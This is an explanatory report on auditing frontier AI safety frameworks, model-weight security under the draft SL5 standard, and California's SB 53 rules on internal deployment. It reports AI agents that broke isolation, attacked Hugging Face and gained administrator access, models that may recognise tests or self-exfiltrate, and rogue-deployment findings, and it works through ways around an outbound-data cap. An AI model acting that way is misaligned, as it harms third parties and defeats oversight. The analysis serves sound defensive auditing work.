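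Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. One resembles the requirement for two signatures on a payment. An employee who wants access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are a large file, a thief would need a long time to copy them. The security standard doesn't cover state programmes that target Anthropic specifically.

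On 14 May 2025, eight days before the announcement, Anthropic narrowed the scope further by changing the policy so that ASL-3 no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. The policy's web page calls this a minor revision (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's reason, given in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that the biological threat involves large numbers of people with access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than a theft to give so many people access. The argument is coherent, but an auditor would want to know whether the threat analysis or the approaching launch prompted the change.

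### From threshold to control objective

CBRN-3 is too vague to serve as a control objective because "significantly assist" can mean many things. The table lists what an objective would have to add, possible wording for biological weapons, and what Anthropic had when it released Opus 4.

| Element | Possible wording | Anthropic in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability measured | How much further science graduates get on named proxy tasks with the model than without it | A definition in words, proxy tasks and expert red-teaming |
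| Elicitation required | The tools, prompts and number of attempts that a determined user could afford, from a list that the testers write before the test | A general duty to match the effort of likely attackers |
| Trigger | The results do not show that the model is well below the danger level | The same |
| Safeguard due | Classifiers and monitoring that have passed their own test | The ASL-3 standards, with seven criteria for safeguards against misuse |
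| Deadline | Before anyone outside the test team uses the model | Safeguards active at the public launch |
| Evidence kept | The test plan, the model's outputs, a hash of the tested weights and the signed decision | Reports on capabilities and on safeguards |

The combined objective is that only the test team uses a new model until one of two conditions is met. Either testers have used every technique on the list and shown that the model is well below the level at which it could substantially help a science graduate make a biological weapon, or the safeguards for that level have passed their own test.

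The value of everything else in the table depends on elicitation. Suppose a model solves a dangerous task on one attempt in ten. A tester who tries once will see it fail 90 percent of the time, but one who tries ten times has about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of seeing at least one success. Testers call these repeated attempts best-of-N sampling, and a patient attacker can make them too.

For elicitation, Anthropic's first policy required testers to use 1 percent of the computing power, repeat the tests every three months and keep a sixfold buffer, so that a somewhat larger model would not cross the threshold unnoticed. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had run one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques such as best-of-N sampling and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. It judged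 the risk of having substantially underestimated its models to be low.

Any auditor would have caught the late tests by checking the dates, and the delays probably did no harm. The missing techniques were more serious because, without them, a dangerous ability could have gone undetected. An auditor with no experience of testing models would have noticed that they were missing only if the policy had listed the techniques it required.

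The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy dropped the 1 percent and the sixfold buffer and extended the interval to six months. It also stopped specifying the tests in advance, because the company's most accurate tests changed too often. These changes may well have improved the testing, but they also made the policy harder to audit.

### Indicators in pairs

The objective above depends on safeguards that "have passed their own test", so someone has to define a pass. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the organisation SaferAI, uses two measurements for this. A key risk indicator measures whether risk has reached a given level, and a key control indicator measures whether safeguards are as strong as that level requires. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator has to reach its own. If the safeguards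 can't meet that threshold, the company pauses development or deployment until they can.

For example, the risk indicator could be the share of steps in a virus-acquisition task that the model gets right, with a threshold of 50 percent. The control indicator could be the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed, with a limit of 1 percent. The company could then release a model that gets 55 percent of the steps right only if fewer than 1 percent of jailbreak attempts succeed. With the capability threshold alone, the company would know that it had to add safeguards but not how effective they had to be.

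By the 3/n rule, 300 random attempts without a success would put the jailbreak rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. But attackers don't choose their attempts at random. They keep trying until something works, and anyone who learns a universal jailbreak can reuse it. Three successes in 1,000 prompts would be a rate of only 0.3 percent, but they would be alarming if all three used the same method. A better indicator might be how many hours skilled attackers need to find their first universal jailbreak.

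ASL-3 had both parts of such a pair, but stated them in words, not numbers. On the risk side, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the CBRN-3 threshold. On the control side, its red-teaming had to show that attackers with realistic resources were "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently. Anthropic deliberately set no number of hours, level of access or pass mark, because the right mark depends on how good the monitoring is and how fast the company can fix a jailbreak. This is reasonable for a system with several layers, but it leaves the auditor relying on Anthropic's own interpretation of "highly unlikely". The red-teaming found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, for which Anthropic said it had identified fixes.

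One of the company's later goals is easier to check. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a February 2026 goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the company's bug-bounty participants combined. The company declared the goal complete in October, after comparing an automated system with the bug bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September.

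Comparing two independent searches also gives an estimate of how many jailbreaks both missed. Suppose one finds 20 jailbreaks, the other finds 12, and eight are on both lists. The second search found eight of the first one's 20, or 40 percent. If its 12 are also 40 percent of all jailbreaks, there are 30 in total. The two searches found 24 between them, so both missed about six. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if some jailbreaks are hard for everyone to find.

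### What an auditor could check

An auditor of the Opus 4 release could have checked most of the procedure. The records should show whether the tests were run before launch and on the model that customers received, whether the testers used the planned techniques, whether the classifiers ran on every service offering the model, and whether two people approved each access to the weights. The trigger is also easy to check, because the company said it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 and the safeguards were on at launch.

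It is much harder to show that the tests would have found the capability. A transcript of the model completing a dangerous task proves that it can, but a failure may be due to a poor prompt, a missing tool, a tester who gave up early, or a model that recognised the test (evaluation awareness). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Proxy tasks add further doubt, since a model that does well on one part of the work may not be able to help a novice complete the rest.

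Activating safeguards when testers are in doubt helps only if they have doubts, and a weak test can leave them falsely confident. An auditor looking for a mistake in May 2025 should therefore have spent more time on Sonnet 4 than on Opus 4, which got the stronger safeguards whether or not it needed them. Sonnet 4 went without them because of its test results, so a failure to elicit its full capabilities could have left it without safeguards it needed.

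Records from after a release have a similar limit. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked multiple accounts whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development, as McPhillips (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. The blocked accounts show that the monitoring catches some misuse, but not how much it misses.

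### How the frameworks have changed

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and on 2 December Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest.

It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first, for known types of weapon, is close to CBRN-3, and for it Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The second covers new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses this threshold when it could replace one of the few hundred or so leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The second threshold is more precise than CBRN-3 because Anthropic describes the team (millions of dollars and recent PhDs), the job, and the point of comparison, which is a world with only the AI models of 2023. But it still doesn't name a test,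 and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

Anthropic also now separates its own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry. For known weapons, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it. Earlier versions of its policy committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment because it believed that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

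GovAI thought it better on balance to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that the company would not follow. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. When Opus 4 came out, a journalist had made a similar complaint, in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, about an early promise concerning ASL-4. Two months before that release, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to define the tests for each new level by the time it built models for the level below. Both sides have a point, but a compliance audit cannot address either complaint, because a company that repeals a rule before breaking it gets no finding.

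Version 3.4 provides for two kinds of outside review. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic specifies that this covers procedural compliance and not substantive outcomes, which makes it a compliance review in Homewood and colleagues' terms. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and outside experts may review its reasoning, which is closer to an adequacy review. The expert review is compulsory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for it, or if the report both has significant redactions and covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research.

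Stelling and colleagues describe the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks as they stood before February 2026. OpenAI had two levels, High and Critical. For High models, it required independent security audits and listed possible safeguards against misuse without firmly committing to them. It promised to halt further development at the Critical level. Google DeepMind had a single critical level for most capabilities and matched these levels with RAND's security levels for model weights. It described safeguards that it "may include" once a model reached a critical level. Neither framework set a measurable standard for how well a safeguard against misuse must work.

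Companies can also act outside their frameworks. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Version 3.4 allows Anthropic to pause at any time, but commits it to delay only in narrow cases, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. A voluntary pause could reduce risk more than any classifier, but an auditor could test it only if the conditions for starting and ending it were written down.

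### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. They took their 65 criteria from work by Campos and colleagues, who had adapted practices from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Two researchers gave the first scores, and two others reviewed all 780. A company that said it "may consider" a measure scored lower than one that committed to it.

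| Group of criteria | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

On the study's scale, 10 percent means that a framework barely acknowledges a subject and 25 percent means that it partly addresses it, so the median of 18 percent falls between the two. The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it copied the best provision that any of the 12 had on each criterion. That score is 54 percent, three times the median.

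The scores on individual criteria are more informative about the control objective than the totals. OpenAI scored 90 percent on matching elicitation to what real attackers could do, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75 percent, and five companies scored zero. No company scored above 10 percent on measurable thresholds for safeguards against misuse, or above 50 percent on showing that its pairs of thresholds keep the remaining risk within its stated limits. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal audit.

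The totals have limits, several of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They scored documents, so a company with strong practices could do badly if its framework was short, and a company could do well by promising much even if it did little. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card despite a commitment to share evaluation results. They also scored whether a commitment existed regardless of its quality, so a company could earn points for a capability threshold that it had set far too high.

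The scores also depend heavily on the choice of criteria. The study gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, while another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20. Campos is one of the study's authors, and the study discloses that SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, write its framework. Anthropic's score is for the version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026.

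The peer ceiling is probably somewhat too high. Any scoring by judgement contains errors, and taking the highest of 12 scores on each criterion tends to select scores that are too high. The best provisions from 12 different companies might also not work together in a single company. Still, Stelling and colleagues published their reasons for all 780 scores, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate the total, which few company ratings allow.

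### Severity and likelihood

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, October 2025), published by the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with international standards for risk management. The standards include ISO 31000, which covers risk in general, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI. Campos is a co-author here too, so the comparison is not fully independent of the SaferAI study.

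Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks have useful features the standards mostly lack, such as capability thresholds, early tests that trigger deeper ones, and testing by outsiders. But under the standards, an organisation judges a risk by the severity and likelihood of the possible harm, and it should be able to explain its limits in those terms. The frameworks' thresholds were only implicitly connected to severity or likelihood. It was also unclear whether the same tier meant the same amount of risk for, say, biological weapons and cyberattacks.

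Aviation, for example, sets an explicit limit by requiring that catastrophic failures occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model raises a novice's chance of making a working biological weapon from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. If 1,000 people a year try, the yearly chance of at least one success rises from about 1 percent to almost 10 percent. If only ten people try, it rises from 0.01 percent to 0.1 percent. A capability test can measure at most the tenfold increase, which is the same in both cases, but the risk is about 100 times higher when 1,000 people try than when ten do.

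The same arithmetic can justify a pair of indicators. If safeguards kept nine in ten of the 1,000 people from getting any help, the yearly chance of a success would fall to about 2 percent. A company that could accept that chance would have a reason to require safeguards of that strength; otherwise, it would need better ones.

A company that sets a threshold has already assumed something about these quantities, including how many people would try, whether or not it has written it down. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and xAI drew a line at 100 deaths or $1 billion, but neither stated what probability of such harm it would accept. Developers could reply that nobody knows how many people would try, and that invented numbers only look precise. Anthropic made a related point in 2024, when it wrote that the science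 of evaluations was not mature enough to predict how large a safety buffer should be. If a company published a range for each quantity, an auditor could not confirm the ranges, but could check whether the threshold follows from them and whether the company changed the threshold when its estimates changed.

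## Security of model weights: the draft Security Level 5 standard

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer may never learn of the theft. The thief can make more copies, retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and run it where the developer has no access. By contrast, a company that pays a false invoice can work out how much it lost and can sometimes recover the money.

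Developers who publish their weights lose control of the model, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Theft has much the same effect, except that the developer did not choose it and may not know who has the model. Controls on weights therefore have to prevent theft, because discovering it afterwards does not recover the copy.

### Five levels of attacker

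COSO, COBIT and ISO/IEC 42001 do not specify how strongly model weights must be protected, which depends on who wants them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, addresses this question. It identifies 38 ways to attack an AI developer and estimates how feasible each one is, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Nevo, the report's lead author, reproduces the list in an essay in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The attacks range from exploiting unpatched software and guessing passwords to bribery, extortion, getting a spy hired, armed break-ins and military takeover.

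RAND then defined five security levels by the attacker that each should stop. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Level | Attacker to stop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A hobbyist who tries leaked passwords |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | A hacker who scans many companies for the same known flaw |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A ransomware gang, or an employee with a grudge |
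| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | An intelligence service that has this company on a long list |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The same service after its government has put this company first |

Frontier safety frameworks can require a low security level. When Nevo wrote the essay, Google DeepMind planned SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measure for comparable models.

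The companies' actual security is harder to establish than their plans. On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, also said neither was fully at SL3.

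Outsiders judge the two companies to be around SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, since an auditor with so little access would have to decline to give an opinion. But according to Faisal, Anthropic's own risk report from August described its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 as not good enough. Its safeguards still did not cover sophisticated insiders, or states that chain together previously unknown software flaws. The company added that no frontier developer could yet stop them.

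Nevo gives two reasons why developers spend too little on security. Much of the harm from a theft falls on other people, and a company that pays for strong security when its competitors don't will fall behind them. Both companies are trying to improve, and OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). But Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the US government should take responsibility for these companies' security rather than leave it to them as a business decision.

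### From a level to a set of controls

SL5 describes an attacker but does not specify what a company should build to defend against it. In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that began in March 2025, published the first draft of a standard that does (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), *SL5 Standard for AI Security*). The contributors include OpenAI's head of information security, Anthropic's deputy head of information security and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), though they do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

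The Task Force doesn't expect any company to adopt SL5 immediately. It wants developers to have the option by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The first version therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and trained staff.

The threat model in the draft Security Level 5 (SL5) standard is an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public. They have years to work, up to $1 billion to spend, a state's infrastructure and decades of accumulated access. The attackers may want to steal or sabotage a "covered model", a model that the company has decided needs SL5 because of its capabilities. They may also want the research and software behind it, the data that goes into it, or enough of its outputs to train an imitation.

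Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company that is close to fully automating AI research. They expect such a company to get more and more of a model's value from using it internally. Their protected network has no connection to the outside world, so a company that also wanted to sell access to a covered model would have to keep a copy somewhere less protected or depart from the design.

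The draft is an overlay, a set of additions and changes to an existing catalogue of controls, NIST SP 800-53, published by the US standards agency. Many controls in the catalogue have blanks for the user to fill in. One of them, AC-3(2), generalises the payment department's two-signature rule by requiring two authorised people for whatever actions the organisation specifies. Under the overlay, a developer should concentrate on operations that involve covered models or their encryption keys. For operations on the weights, at least one of the two people must hold the highest staff clearance.

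The overlay gives definite answers for other blanks. SP 800-53 lets the organisation choose where to install vestibules with interlocking doors, which stop one person from following another inside. The overlay specifies every entrance to and exit from the protected area, so an auditor could check compliance by walking round the building with a floor plan.

The latest version of the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), updated on 4 June, has 43 controls in ten families and includes only controls with long lead times. The full standard will build on the US Defense Department's requirements for classified systems, and the Task Force has left the mapping between the two to later versions. A company could therefore meet all 43 controls and still be well short of SL5.

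### What a developer would have to build

The protected network may cover several sites, but no part of it may connect to an outside network. Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. Within the network, Weight Enclaves hold the systems that need the weights to train, run or study a covered model. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Programmers cannot work interactively inside it. Experiments that AI models write and run take place elsewhere in the network, in confined environments with looser rules on code.

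All of this equipment sits in Red Zones, which follow the rules for rooms where the US government handles its most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, and staff may not bring in wireless devices. Electronic equipment gives off radio signals that can reveal what it is processing, so the rooms and the racks that process covered models must both be shielded. The rack shielding must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

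The AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the computing, must protect the model even from the host computer that controls them. They must encrypt data passing between chips, refuse unsigned code, and block the host from reading their memory. An attacker who took over the host would then see only encrypted data. The chips on sale do not fully meet these requirements. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the host's processor for part of the protection, and commercial chips are not designed to withstand physical attacks. Developers must tell manufacturers what they need years ahead, because nobody can add these features to a finished chip.

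Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels. All staff complete a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and people at the top two levels and their references are also interviewed. The company rescreens staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be there at all times.

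Ten of the 43 controls mainly require the company to follow NIST's existing guide to supply chain risk, on matters such as counterfeit parts and backup suppliers. The company must also test a sample of new accelerators to confirm that their security features work. The draft also treats data as part of the supply chain, so anything from outside, including training data and code, must stay in a separate staging area until the company has screened it for content that could corrupt or manipulate a model.

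### Questions the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that several of these requirements may not be achievable. They describe the proposed staff vetting as the strongest a private company can feasibly do, but do not know whether it is enough against a state. Developers might need classified contracts or new laws to get government help. Privacy law in California and Illinois may also limit how closely a company can monitor its staff.

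The draft requires outside data to be screened, but states that even the best available screening methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. An auditor could confirm from the logs that every file was screened, and the control could therefore have perfect operating effectiveness, while its design effectiveness would still be poor against the attackers the standard is meant to stop.

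It is also uncertain whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a state, even with two encryption devices. The draft therefore bans direct network connections between enclaves and requires transfers above an enclave's outbound limit to travel on encrypted drives. These rules could make it impractical to train one model at several distant sites, because the sites normally exchange large amounts of data throughout training.

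The draft lets a company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify that a Red Zone meets the rules. A smaller open question, raised by Thiergart and colleagues, is whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. To an auditor, the arrangement is like a finance director signing off the payment controls. An outside assessor could fix the lack of independence, but would need access to the building and enough expertise to test its shielding.

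The draft also counts misaligned AI models, which might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company, as insider threats. This version has no measures specific to them. Thiergart and colleagues expect the defences against states to protect against much of this threat too, and plan to address it more directly in later versions.

### NIST's own overlays

NIST has been preparing its own overlays, separate from the Task Force's, since August 2025, when it published a concept paper. It plans overlays for generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. They would be voluntary, and NIST originally aimed to publish the first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025.

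On 20 October 2026, NIST changed the project's name from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems. An executive order of 29 September had told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their language. The project still covers ordinary chat assistants and forecasting models, and the new name does not mean that it now concerns superhuman machines.

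When it made that change, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* page listed only the concept paper and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, from January. NIST had not issued the overlay for developers, which comes fourth in the outline's release order (NIST, 2026). NIST intends the developers' overlay to connect the controls in SP 800-53 with its guidance on secure development and on the misuse of powerful models. For now, an auditor who wants criteria for protecting weights against states has to combine the general SP 800-53 catalogue with the Task Force's draft.

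### A cap on outbound data

SP 800-53's control SC-7(10) requires organisations to prevent exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data, and to test their defences at intervals they choose. The draft overlay adds a physical limit on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave, which is unusually easy to quantify. Like the similar limit in Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, it relies on the weights being far larger than the model's useful outputs.

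If the weights take up W bytes and the limit is B bytes a second, a complete copy needs at least

t = W / B

seconds to leave. As an illustration, suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabyte a second. The copy then needs 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. An ordinary data-centre connection of 10 gigabits a second would carry it in under half an hour. The limit would hardly affect text, because 1 megabyte holds more than 150,000 words of English.

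A workable control objective is that no one can send out a usable copy of the weights before the company would notice and stop them. An auditor who assesses design effectiveness would have to ask whether 23 days is really the minimum, and there are reasons to doubt it:

- A thief may not need the full file. Developers often compress models by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, with some loss of quality. That would cut the 2 terabytes to half a terabyte, which could leave in under six days.
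- The company may have several enclaves. If five of them hold the same model, each with its own limit, a thief could take a fifth of the weights from each and finish in under five days.
- The attacker in the threat model can wait. At 1 megabyte a second, about 31 terabytes could leave in a year, enough for more than 15 complete copies.

On the other hand, the thief has to share the connection with legitimate traffic. Using all of it would block the model's outputs, and staff would soon notice. If the thief used only a tenth of the capacity to avoid detection, the theft would take about 230 days.

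Thiergart and colleagues write that the limit prevents theft of the weights "even if attempts go undetected". That is true only if the limit is low enough that the theft would take longer than the attacker is willing to wait. To make stealing 2 terabytes take two years, the company would have to cut the limit to about 32 kilobytes, or roughly 5,000 words, a second. That rate might be enough for a research team but not for thousands of AI agents writing code. The draft tells companies to set the limit based on the model's size and their own threat model, and lists the right numbers as an open question.

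The limit also protects only large files. Ten megabytes of research code could pass through in ten seconds and might help a rival more than last year's weights would, so other controls have to protect that code.

An auditor could test most of the operation of the control directly:

| Part of the control | Possible test | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The speed limit | Send a large dummy file out of the enclave with administrator rights and time it | Very little, on the day of the test |
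| The total that left | Compare the meter's daily readings with the maximum, 86.4 gigabytes at 1 megabyte a second | Whether someone has altered the meter |
| The size of the weights | Measure the file and the smallest version that still works well | Whether someone will find a better compression method |
| The number of exits | Trace every cable and compare the register of drives with the drives themselves | Exits that nobody has recorded |
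| The time to detection | Start a slow leak of dummy data unannounced and count the days until staff react | Leaks that a skilled attacker disguises better |

The speed test does not need 59 trials, because a hardware limit should behave the same way every time, whereas a person who approves payments may be more careful on some days than others. The greater danger is that someone replaces the device, changes its settings or bypasses it with another cable, so the auditor should inspect the device and its maintenance records at several unannounced times during the year.

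The drives deserve particular attention because they are an authorised way around the limit. A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and a person can carry it out of the building in a few minutes. For drives, the auditor must again rely on two signatures and a register, which will not show a drive that nobody recorded.

### Attackers with unknown methods

Suppose a developer passes an audit of all 43 controls, and professional testers then make 300 attempts to steal the weights and fail every time. As with jailbreaks, the 3/n rule would apply only to attempts like those the testers made. The attacker in the threat model has methods years ahead of public knowledge, and no auditor can draw a random sample of them.

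Nevo proposes that the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA, which have such skills, test important AI systems by attacking them every quarter. They would use undisclosed software flaws, physical intrusion and employees' credentials, in operations that commercial testers cannot reproduce. The results would be much better evidence of a system's security than an ordinary penetration test, and each successful attack would reveal a weakness to fix. A failed attack would be harder to interpret, because another country's agencies may know different flaws, and American agencies might not want to use their best methods on a company's network.

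Some controls depend less than others on knowing the attacker's methods. Software that screens data for known types of attack may miss a new one, but the cap on outbound data works even against a thief who enters through a flaw nobody else has discovered. The cap fails if the attacker corrupts the chip that enforces it or finds another way to get the weights out.

The two encryption devices also offer some protection against unknown attack methods, because the attacker needs a flaw in both. If each device independently had a 10 percent chance of containing an exploitable flaw, the attacker would have a 1 percent chance of getting through both. If both manufacturers used the same faulty component, the second device might add no protection. An auditor can confirm that the devices have different makers, but would have to examine the designs to find out whether they share parts.

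An auditor could give reasonable assurance that the known connections from an enclave carried no more than 1 megabyte a second over a given year, but the same evidence would not support an opinion that no state could steal the weights. The draft defines SL5 more modestly, as security that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the most capable states.

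## Internal deployment: California's reporting rule and evaluators inside the companies

The controls in the SL5 draft protect the weights of internally used models from theft. They do much less to prevent harm from people with authorized access or from the model itself, and most other safeguards start too late to help. For example, an auditor who confirmed that Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 were running at the public launch would not have learned how staff used the model before then.

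### Work before release

If a developer gives a new model to 2,000 engineers 80 working days before releasing it to the public, and each engineer gives it 20 tasks a day, it will have done 3.2 million tasks before any control on public release applies. Some of those tasks may involve the company's security systems or the training of its next model.

Stix and colleagues gave the first full account of this problem in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 primer from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming. They saw almost no governance of internal deployment and described two dangers. A company might use a model with unintended aims for AI research, where it could influence its successors. Or a small group might use very capable systems to gain power without outsiders knowing what the systems could do. Gomez and colleagues cite the primer for a more practical list of harms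 that can occur before release: insider misuse, theft, and harmful actions by the system itself.

Misuse is easier inside the company because internal versions of a model may lack the safeguards that customers get. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes models that ran without their usual cyber safeguards because they were undergoing pre-release evaluations. An employee with access to such a version doesn't need a jailbreak to misuse it. The weights can also be stolen as soon as they exist, and every team, tool and server that uses the model adds another way to reach them.

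An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is the clearest example of AI systems themselves causing harm. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They ran code on its production servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems.

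Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that this trouble arose much earlier in development than the final model, which is what outsiders have usually tested. It adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, and testing the model alone cannot show, for example, whether the company's monitors cover every deployment.

### What California requires

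California's Senate Bill 53 was the first American law on frontier AI safety, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, which the legislation tracker BillTrack50 describes as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk extends well beyond public release. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a company's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. "Storage" can cover stolen model weights, and "use" covers a model that only staff can access.

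Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, large developers produce four kinds of document.

| Document | What it covers | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | How the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use | Always public, with a yearly review | Everyone, apart from redactions |
| Transparency report | The results of risk assessments and any part that outside evaluators played | With each new frontier model | Everyone, apart from redactions |
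| Internal-use summary | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Incident report | Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | The same office, which publishes anonymised totals yearly from 2027 |

Developers may redact the public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law firm ZwillGen. They send the internal-use summaries to the state through a confidential channel, and the law exempts those summaries from California's Public Records Act. The public can therefore read how a company plans to handle internal risk but not what it found.

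An auditor could easily check that the summaries went out on time, but their content depends on what work the company chose to do. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, quotes the law as requiring the developer to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer can't skip the subject, because its published framework has to cover internal use and the law penalises a company that does not follow its own framework. But the law sets no tests or pass mark, and a few pages could be enough.

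The timing requirements are also loose. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to use a model "extensively" internally, but the law doesn't define "extensively". The quarterly summary may arrive after use has begun. If companies start using new models at random times, the state learns about each one six or seven weeks later on average. Major releases are about 110 days apart, so a model could do much of its internal work before the state learns about it.

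On the default schedule, the first summaries were due around the end of March 2026. They are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge them unless a developer publishes its own. The Office of Emergency Services' first yearly report, due from January 2027, won't help with this, because the California Legislature describes it as covering critical safety incidents, not the assessments of internal use.

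The best public account of the law's first quarter is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models and information on how they used and monitored AI. METR examined whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust against efforts to shut it down.

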